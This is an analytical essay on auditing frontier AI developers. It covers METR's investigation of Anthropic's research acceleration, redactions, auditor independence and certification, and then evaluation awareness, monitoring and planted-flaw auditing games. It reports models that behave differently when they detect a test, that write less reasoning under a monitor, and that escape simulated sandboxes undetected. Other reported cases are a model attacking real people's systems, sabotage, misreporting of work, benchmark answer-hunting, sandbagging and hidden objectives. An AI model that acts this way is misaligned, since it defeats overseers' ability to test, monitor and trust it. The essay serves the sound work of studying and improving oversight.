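Even an accurate audit can mislead if readers take it to cover more than it did. Auditors might find that a company's main public model is well controlled, while a riskier version with wider permissions runs inside the company. Or the company might give a system a new tool the week after auditors test it. Brundage and colleagues call these abstraction errors and want auditors to judge the company as a whole.

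Several of the paper's 40-odd contributors work for organisations, including METR, that carry out or support such assessments, so they have an interest in seeing auditing grow. The levels are still useful because they help outsiders ask how much an audit could have detected.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In autumn 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may have less time to notice and fix dangerous behaviour.

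It also bears on the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in Anthropic's own safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects its models to improve at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

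In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

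In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of an estimate of 1.97, but a reader of the public report could not have known how close the estimate was to the threshold, or that Anthropic thought the threshold might already have been crossed. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

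This was the second time that year METR had criticized Anthropic's reporting on the subject. In May, METR (2026) said that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR had also seen non-public evidence, and that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone.

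METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the autumn investigation, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. Since October 2025, scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

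The answer depended on how METR analysed the data, and other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The tasks on the index have clear right answers, and progress on messier work may be slower or faster.

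METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. Cotra takes this to mean that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Anthropic had written in a filing for its planned share sale that it might "imminently" do so. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

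### What Anthropic took out

The public can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

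Anthropic also withdrew a planned check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR was going to examine how the company split its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* names this allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track, and gives a snapshot of the company's own figures. Those figures would be more convincing if METR had finished the check. METR's investigation lasted months and covered a good deal of internal data, but it falls short of AAL-2 in this respect because auditors at that level would expect to see the underlying records. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

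On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, replied that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster. Anthropic refused to give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

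The case for secrecy is stronger here than it was for the FBI's bullet data, because publishing evidence of a danger could increase it. If Anthropic's records show which research methods work best, rivals who read them could speed up their research too. Anthropic also argues that some safety information would help malicious actors. Brundage and colleagues agree that many such details should stay confidential, so they favour auditors over full public disclosure.

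But the redactions also protect the company's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose a particular redaction serves. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second expert reading it might have reached a different figure, just as Houston's firearms examiners disagreed more often when they could not see each other's conclusions.

A company can get a second opinion without publishing its evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give full reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The UK's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic under confidential terms, could read the evidence and say whether it agreed with METR. It may be better suited than a parliamentary committee to protecting trade secrets.

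### Can METR be independent?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many of METR's people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't send those supervisors away.

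The autumn investigation supports some of this. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Brundage and colleagues would require a cooling-off period for anyone moving between auditing and the industry. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions.

Still, METR said publicly that Anthropic's February argument was inadequate, that its August wording understated the acceleration, and that the company had withheld most of the best evidence in November. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would have been less likely to publish any of these criticisms, so they are good evidence that METR will criticise the company on matters of this size. They are weaker evidence of how METR would behave if it found something that could ruin Anthropic.

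It is harder to tell what companies do about such findings. In October METR reported gaps that outsiders had found in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the gaps that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

### Auditors and the people who pay them

Gyges's complaint is about access and friendship, but most auditors in other industries also depend on their clients for money. In a randomised trial in Gujarat, India, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when that changes (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

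Gujarat required many industrial plants to have their pollution audited every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. Researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technical staff repeated the measurements at some of the plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

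Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. If the auditors never failed a clean plant, they passed 52 of every 59 dirty ones. A clean plant was then only about 1.1 times as likely to pass as a dirty one, so a reader would have learned almost nothing from a pass.

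Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. If that reduction applied evenly to the particle readings, the share of dirty plants that passed would fall from 88% to about 18%, and the likelihood ratio of a pass would rise to nearly 6. The new system also led plants to cut their pollution, probably because managers could no longer count on a favourable report. Most of the cuts came from the plants that had been polluting most.

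The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements had the largest effect. Pollution is also easier to measure again than the risk of an AI catastrophe. A second team could rerun a company's tests on the same model, as Brundage and colleagues propose for AAL-2, but no one can later measure whether a "low" risk rating was right. There are also so few qualified AI evaluators that assigning them at random might mean choosing between two or three.

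METR has avoided the worst of the payment problem. It took no money from Anthropic for the autumn work, only free use of the company's models, which it needed mostly for analysing data. In August it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments. But METR still can't work without access, which the company can withdraw at any time. A central fund for auditors' fees would not help with this. Outside evaluators would need a right of entry that the company can't revoke, like the one Texas gave its forensic science commission over crime laboratories.

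Brundage and colleagues draw a similar lesson from financial auditing. Enron and the German payments company Wirecard both collapsed after their accounts were approved by auditors who depended on a small number of large clients. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that stop AI companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a public body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. Private auditors would do most of the auditing, because governments struggle to hire enough experts and to keep up with new models. This arrangement would also avoid giving one institution all the power to judge AI companies.

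### The case for a certificate

Some reformers think buyers need a simpler signal than an audit report. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, propose that independent bodies certify AI systems based on what happens when people use them. Certificates in healthcare, food safety and security already let buyers rely on work they can't inspect.

Their main argument comes from the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. Suppose buyers would pay $100 for a safe AI system and $40 for an unsafe one, half of the systems are safe, and all makers describe their products in the same reassuring words. Buyers will pay about $70 for any of them. A company that spends $35 more than its rivals on safety can't recover the money, so it has a reason to stop. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a survey of 56 venture-capital investors. In it, 73% thought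 companies with stronger practices would probably do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that neither voluntary disclosure nor internal safety teams make certification unnecessary. A company that documents its weaknesses gives material to competitors and to anyone who wants to sue it, while a company that stays quiet avoids this risk. Readers also can't verify voluntary disclosures. Companies can dissolve their internal safety teams, and outsiders had little say when Meta disbanded its responsible AI team and Microsoft closed its ethics and society division.

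Papakonstantinou and colleagues also find existing tests, standards and regulation insufficient. Benchmarks measure a model's answers under controlled conditions, while harm depends on who uses the system, for what and with what supervision. Some models can also detect that they are being tested. Technical standards cover parts of a system's life but not its use. Regulation usually comes after harm has occurred, and companies may treat the legal minimum as a target. They therefore want certificates to show that a system both does good and avoids harm.

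A certificate's value depends on how often unsafe systems get one. At the prices above, if a check passed 95% of safe systems and 90% of unsafe ones, buyers would pay about $71 for a certified system and $60 for an uncertified one. The certificate would be worth $11, much less than the extra $35 the company spent on safety. If only 5% of unsafe systems passed, the prices would be $97 and $43, and the $54 difference would more than cover the extra $35. These prices assume that buyers know the pass rates. If they don't, systems approved by a lenient certifier could sell as well as those approved by a strict one, and companies would prefer the lenient certifier.

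Forensic laboratories already had certificates, but the assessors who issued them didn't know the right answers. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want to avoid this weakness by measuring outcomes. That should work for a system that screens job applicants or reads X-rays, since people can eventually check many of its decisions. It works badly for catastrophic risks, because the purpose of checking is to prevent the outcome.

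They also describe the problem as a "trust gap", citing a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. That figure doesn't show that people trust the companies less than they should. If a certification scheme raised public confidence without revealing anything about reliability, the result would be manufactured trust.

### What the state laws require

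American states have begun to make some voluntary practices mandatory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest rules to companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require them to use any.

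SB 53 lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the redactions and the reasons for them, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years, so a later investigator could learn what a company knew. A similar rule might have gotten the FBI's bullet-lead records to reviewers sooner.

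The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Because it covers misleading statements, it can apply to a sentence that is accurate but leaves readers with the wrong impression. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

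New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers (November 2026) reports in *New York RAISE Act* that the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and they can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits will give outsiders a regular check that companies can't decline. But if the companies choose and pay their own auditors, they will recreate the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The state could reduce that risk cheaply by having a second team repeat a sample of each auditor's work.

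### The case against mandatory audits

The best argument against requiring audits now is that nobody knows how to do them well. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, supports a role for outside evaluators but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. An accountant checks a company's books against settled rules, but AI companies don't make standard claims about losing control of their systems that an auditor could confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and a company may have trained its models, deliberately or not, to do well on tests of good behaviour.

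Under such conditions an auditor would mostly check paperwork, as the assessors in Colorado did, and the public might take a clean report as evidence that the models were safe. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this danger, noting that people have long expected financial audits to rule out fraud although auditors promise much less. A legal requirement could also come too early and lock in whatever methods exist at the time.

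Audits also take up companies' and auditors' time. Few people have the skills to assess a frontier model, and if every large developer needs a full audit each year, those people may have less time to develop better tests. Secrets could also leak from any auditor with deep access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

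These are good reasons to be modest about what an early audit shows, but most of them aren't reasons to wait. Auditors can already check whether a company ran the tests it described, whether it reported the failures, and whether its public report matches its private one. METR made this last comparison in August's case and found a difference that mattered, even though the science of catastrophic risk isn't settled. The risk of leaks and the limits on auditors' time are reasons to begin with the few largest developers, as all three state laws do.

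Cotra proposes that companies publish more of the evidence itself, so that many researchers can argue about what it means and standards can develop. Outside geneticists improved DNA analysis this way after the Castro case. But the proposal conflicts directly with the redactions in METR's November report, where the evidence that would have been most useful to other researchers was what Anthropic most wanted to keep from its competitors.

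## Can AI systems be tested blind, and are the tests' error rates known?

An evaluator with full access to an AI company would still have to test its models, and a good result means little if a model behaves well only when it detects a test. Houston's laboratory dealt with this problem by disguising test cases as ordinary work. Tests of AI models are harder to disguise, and recent models often raise the possibility of a test unprompted.

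### How a model notices a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it. It can start from clues as small as the neat handwriting that gave away some of Houston's cases. To test an AI agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, evaluators usually build a simulated computer, whose folder names or system settings may look artificial. A 2026 review on the forum LessWrong, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, describes an experiment in which models sorted 1,000 prompts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Newer models may well do better, since the review also cites evidence that awareness grows with model size.

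Training models on scenarios that resemble their tests adds to the problem. Anthropic found that the artificial scenarios it used to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 were very similar to some of the model's training material. During the later stages of training, the model went from mentioning a test in 20% of those scenarios to 80%. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 misbehaved on reworded versions of a published test but not on the original wording, and took this as a sign that training had fitted the model to the original prompts.

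### Several measures, several answers

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts and count how often it mentions a test. This method misses awareness the model doesn't write down. It also becomes less reliable if a developer rewards the model for reasoning that looks good, because the model may learn to leave things out. According to the LessWrong review, Anthropic accidentally let the reasoning text influence training in about 7.8% of episodes for two of its 2026 models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

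Researchers can also look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. One method uses a probe, a simple formula that estimates from these numbers whether the model is treating its situation as a test. Another uses a second AI model to describe the activations in words. A probe may respond to something that often accompanies test awareness rather than to the awareness itself, and the second model may invent details.

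For Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, the probe found signs of awareness in 7.6% of the turns in Anthropic's behavioural tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a separate summary of the same findings, gives a figure of about 29% of transcripts. The two figures are compatible because a transcript can contain many turns and is counted if even one shows signs of awareness.

Anthropic used a stricter criterion for Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator with tools for reading activations reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's internal sense of being in a test was connected to a concrete choice it made. cheema reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These percentages don't measure whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

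In December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a much higher figure. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic had already found that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and thinks this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

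### Why a good result loses value

Suppose a sound model passes a safety test 95% of the time. An unsound model passes 10% of the time if it doesn't suspect a test, and always passes if it does. If the unsound model never suspects a test, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 9.5 and raises an outsider's confidence that a model is sound from 50% to 90%. If it suspects a test 43% of the time, it passes about 49% of the time, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 2 and a pass raises confidence only to 66%. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, it passes almost as often as a sound model, and a pass provides no useful evidence of soundness.

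This is a worst case, because a model can consider the possibility that it's in a test without believing it, and can believe it without acting on the belief. Researchers have therefore tried changing a model's awareness of being tested to see whether its behaviour changes too. akulakov's *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning* describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the activity associated with test awareness inside Mythos Preview. The model then cooperated more with misuse and became slightly more deceptive. The changes were small but consistent, so the ordinary test results made the model look somewhat better than it was.

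However, test awareness can also make a model look worse. Xiong and colleagues (2025), whose work the LessWrong review summarises, rewrote test prompts to look more like ordinary messages while keeping their meaning. Across several leading models of the time, deception fell by about 25% on average and honesty rose by about 13%. A possible reason is that some obvious tests seem to invite the model to play a villain. An outsider therefore can't correct a published score by subtracting a fixed amount, and needs to know whether awareness raised or lowered that model's score on that test.

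When a model suspects it is being tested, bad results are still more informative than good ones. After Mythos 5 attacked real people's systems during a British security test in July, AISI researchers ran simulated versions of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and justified this with invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since a model that concludes on poor grounds that its targets are simulated could do the same in real use.

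The improvement in later models is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested when investigating the incident, but disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or greater awareness of being evaluated. Both explanations predict the same test results, so more tests of the same kind wouldn't settle the question.

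### What Houston's figure leaves out

Houston's analysts recognised 51 of 901 completed hidden cases, or about 6%. AISI's 96% is about 16 times as high, but that ratio doesn't measure the relative quality of the disguises.

Houston counted only analysts who reported a case as a test, and they faced a small penalty if they were wrong. AISI used a much lower threshold, counting any run in which the model considered the possibility. AISI's researchers could also read the model's written reasoning, while Houston's quality staff could not know about suspicions that analysts kept to themselves. If Houston had also counted analysts who only considered the possibility, its figure would have been higher.

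The two figures also lack a common baseline. An analyst in Houston sees mostly real cases and rarely declares one a test, so a declaration is informative. To interpret the 96%, one would need to know how often the same model considers the possibility that it is being tested during real work. If it did so in 90% of real tasks, the thought would hardly distinguish tests from real work, and the model might be unable to reliably behave differently in tests. If it did so in only 10%, the thought would be about ten times as common in tests, and the model could use it to adjust its behaviour. A fair comparison with Houston would mix real tasks with tests, ask the model to identify the tests, and penalise false alarms.

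### More realistic tests

Some chat tests are easy to disguise. The LessWrong review reports that adding typing errors and phrases such as "my teacher sent me this" drastically reduced evaluation awareness. Tests of agents are harder to disguise because evaluators have to make a whole computer system look convincing. In its September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists the realism of its scenarios and of its sandboxes as two separate blind spots, and warns that flaws in a sandbox can reveal to the model that it is being tested.

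Evaluators can also build tests from real use. OpenAI removed identifying details from real conversations and had models respond to them, and the models could barely distinguish these tests from actual use. This works well for faults that appear in ordinary conversations, but less well for the dangerous conduct that worries evaluators most, because few ordinary users give a model the opportunity to, for example, disable its own monitoring. Anthropic seeds some of its audits with real sessions from its own staff, but sparingly, because a test built from one session can be too specific to it and a transcript that one model produced looks unfamiliar to another.

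Even a well-disguised test loses its value if developers train on it, because they can no longer tell whether the model has improved or has only learned the test. The LessWrong review favours keeping some tests private from the companies. Proficiency testing has the same difficulty, since an examiner who has already seen the vendor's bullets learns nothing useful from seeing them again. But AI developers face a stronger temptation than laboratories, because a test that reveals bad behaviour is also good material for training it away.

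Realistic tests can still cover too few scenarios. AISI found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6, but it cites evaluation awareness and the limited number of scenarios as weaknesses of its sabotage tests.

### Watching real work

Monitoring checks what a model does in real use, so it doesn't need to be disguised as a test must be. Developers usually have a second AI model read the first one's actions, its written reasoning or both. In the September card, Anthropic reports that automated monitoring of Fable 5.1, the version of Mythos 5.1 with stronger safeguards, found no overtly malicious actions and no long-running deception. To judge how reassuring that is, an outsider would need to know how often the monitor misses such behavior.

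A 2026 result allows a rough estimate of how often a related search misses incidents. After missing a security incident, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found all four known incidents again, but a search that missed half of all incidents would still do so about 6% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the search misses fewer than one incident in 20, Anthropic would need to test it on about 59 known incidents without a miss. It could plant realistic fake incidents among the transcripts for this purpose, as Houston's quality staff plant test cases among those from the police.

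AISI has measured monitors more directly. Its researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs where it made an attempt, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of them. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

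Reading a model's reasoning may not make up for this. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among models it had tested was about six minutes. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Monitoring is still useful, particularly for conduct that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, but in real use it detects harm only after the harm has occurred.

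### Which claims come with an error rate?

AI companies publish far more numbers than forensic laboratories did before 2009. The table gives some results from 2026 with their reported uncertainty. A jailbreak is a technique for getting around a model's safeguards.

| Result | Uncertainty given | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's audit scores for Mythos 5.1 | 95% confidence intervals | Misconduct that the judge missed or that appears only in real use |
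| Mythos 5.1 misreported its own work in 0.18% of shared training tasks | 95% confidence interval | Cases that were not clear-cut |
| AISI's count of cheating attempts in its tests | Estimated miss rate, from known examples | Cheating unlike those examples |
| No critical-severity jailbreak found for Opus 5.5 | None in the card's summary | How often the search would find one that existed |
| Anthropic's rating of catastrophic risk | The word "low" | The probability itself |

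A confidence interval shows how much a score might change if the company repeated the test on a fresh sample. It doesn't cover errors that would recur every time, such as a judge that always misses a certain kind of lie. For example, Anthropic deliberately built its classifier for misreported work, an automated system that sorts transcripts, to flag only clear-cut cases. This keeps false accusations low, but the true rate could be well above 0.18%.

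AISI handled the same problem better in its work on cheating. Researchers collected examples of cheating by hand, checked how many the automated monitor missed, and presented the final counts as lower bounds. This check takes little work for anyone who has some labelled examples, and it gives readers the false negative rate, which a count alone leaves out.

Automated graders need this kind of check because they do so much of the judging. In the audit of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions in which an AI investigator tried to provoke bad behaviour and an AI judge scored the result on several dozen dimensions. Mythos 5, the tested model's predecessor, was the judge and one of the two investigators. The other investigator was a variant of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful. A judge from the same family may share the tested model's blind spots, much as a second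 examiner with the same training may repeat the first one's mistake.

Anthropic tests a model for one kind of favouritism by having it score the same bad transcript twice, once labelled as Claude's work and once as the work of another company's model. Mythos 5.1 was about 0.1 points out of ten more lenient when told that Claude was the author. That bias is small, and Anthropic deserves credit for measuring it, but the experiment tests only whether the judge is more lenient because of Claude's name. It can't detect faults that the judge doesn't recognise as faults.

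Models also reason about their graders. Anthropic found that during training, Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader it had not been told about in most of its long coding tasks. By the end of training, it did so in around 5% of tasks meant to teach good conduct. That rate is low, but in those cases a model could learn to please the grader instead of behaving well.

A confidence interval doesn't help if a company doesn't disclose how many tests it ran, and the number of unreported tests is the hardest of these figures to find. A company can also decide what a result means after seeing it if it hasn't fixed a threshold beforehand. Mowshowitz makes this complaint about the biological tests of Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model hadn't reached Anthropic's second biological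 threshold. Mowshowitz agreed but wanted to know what number would have changed the decision.

### Leaked, selected and sponsored benchmarks

Another problem with the scores that companies use to advertise their models is that some models find the answers. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, Opus 4.6 tried to find the benchmark's answers online and decrypt them instead of doing the searches, according to the LessWrong review. Anthropic now tests for a milder version of this by leaving the solutions to coding tasks where a model can find them and counting how often it uses one without telling the user.

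Companies can also choose which results the public sees. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the best score would on average have been about two standard errors above their true level by luck. Some versions were presumably better than others, so part of any gain was real, but a reader who saw only the best score couldn't tell how much.

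A company that pays for a benchmark may also get to see the questions. In January 2025 the research group Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI had not disclosed this clearly when it introduced the benchmark, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about it. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and nobody has shown that it did. But outsiders had to rely on an unpublished promise, which an outside benchmark is supposed to make unnecessary. Testing on problems withheld from the sponsor, which Epoch AI also planned, gives better evidence.

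### Declining to answer

Firearms examiners can avoid errors in a study by answering "inconclusive", and AI models can likewise decline to answer when they don't know a fact. But most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and a refusal to answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score. This encourages models to answer too often, the opposite of the incentive for examiners.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis, counts refusals separately. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

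The effect on users depends on how many questions a model can answer correctly without guessing, as well as how often it guesses. The table below uses the highest and lowest of these rates, with the illustrative assumption that both models can answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly without guessing.

| | Guesses on 59% of the rest | Guesses on 4% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 600 |
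| Wrong | 236 | 16 |
| Declined | 164 | 384 |
| Accuracy on all questions | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong among answers given | 28% | 2.6% |
| Net score (correct minus wrong, per question) | 0.36 | 0.58 |

The two models have the same ordinary accuracy score, although a user should trust an answer from the second far more. As with the bullet studies, a reader needs the counts of correct, wrong and declined answers, because any single figure rewards either too much guessing or too much caution. Anthropic published all three for Mythos 5.1, which had a net score of 0.57. It declined to answer less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more correct answers and more wrong ones.

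### Where the analogy breaks down

A firearms laboratory can create ground truth by firing a known gun. Artificial Analysis can do something similar by using factual questions with known answers. But nobody can create ground truth for the claim that a model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe, and developers replace their models every few months.

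Tests for smaller misdeeds have a problem of scale. If a dangerous act never occurs in an audit of 4,100 sessions, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 0.07% per session, even if the sessions are independent. That rate would be excellent for a forensic examiner who handles a few hundred cases a year. But a widely used model might have a million comparable sessions, in which the act could occur as many as about 730 times. The audit can't rule out a serious problem, even if the model never suspected it was being tested.

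In other respects, models are easier to test than people. Evaluators can give the same model the same task thousands of times, change one detail, erase any memory of earlier attempts and inspect its activations, while a laboratory could not do all this with an examiner. But evaluators learn little about the next model from thousands of runs of this one, just as a laboratory would learn little about other examiners from thousands of answers by one.

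Companies therefore have to argue that the risk of catastrophe is low instead of measuring it. In its August risk report, Anthropic supports the claim that severe, hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" with four arguments: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the current models, and its own alignment tests. It rates each argument separately, in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". Four arguments should support the conclusion better than one, but how much better depends on whether they could all fail for the same reason. If models had been hiding their misalignment during tests for several generations, both the record of earlier models and the tests of the current one would look reassuring. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

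### Planting a flaw

The closest AI equivalent to testing firearms examiners with a known gun is testing auditors with a model that has a known flaw. In these exercises, often called auditing games, one team deliberately trains a flaw into a model and another tries to find it. Because the first team knows what the flaw is, it can count how often auditors miss it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of the automated scorers used in training, and to hide that this was its aim. They then gave the model to four teams that didn't know what the flaw was. Three teams found it, using methods such as searching the training data and examining the model's activations. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages as an ordinary customer would, did not find it.

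This result suggests that access matters, and most outside evaluators have access closer to the fourth team's than to that of the other three. But all four teams examined the same flaw in the same model, so the exercise can't supply a general miss rate. It also didn't measure false alarms, because every team received the flawed model. Live in the Future describes a similar game in which Anthropic tried out a newer tool for reading activations on a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5.

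AISI published a more demanding game in December 2025, which tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A red team trained some models to hide their abilities and left others normal, and a blue team could not reliably tell which were which. Methods that relied only on a model's answers failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker ones convincingly. Some methods that used activations looked more promising, but later checks showed that they could also wrongly flag normal models as sandbagging. Including normal models made this exercise more informative than one in which every model had a flaw, for the same reason that a firearms study needs pairs from different guns.

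A planted-flaw exercise that includes both flawed and sound models can show how much a clean verdict should raise confidence in a model. Suppose auditors find the flaw in 75% of flawed models and wrongly report one in 10% of sound models. A sound model then gets a clean verdict 90% of the time and a flawed one 25% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 3.6. Someone who was 50% confident that a model was sound before the audit should be 78% confident after a clean verdict. Companies now often report that they looked for a problem and found none, but readers have no way to make this calculation.

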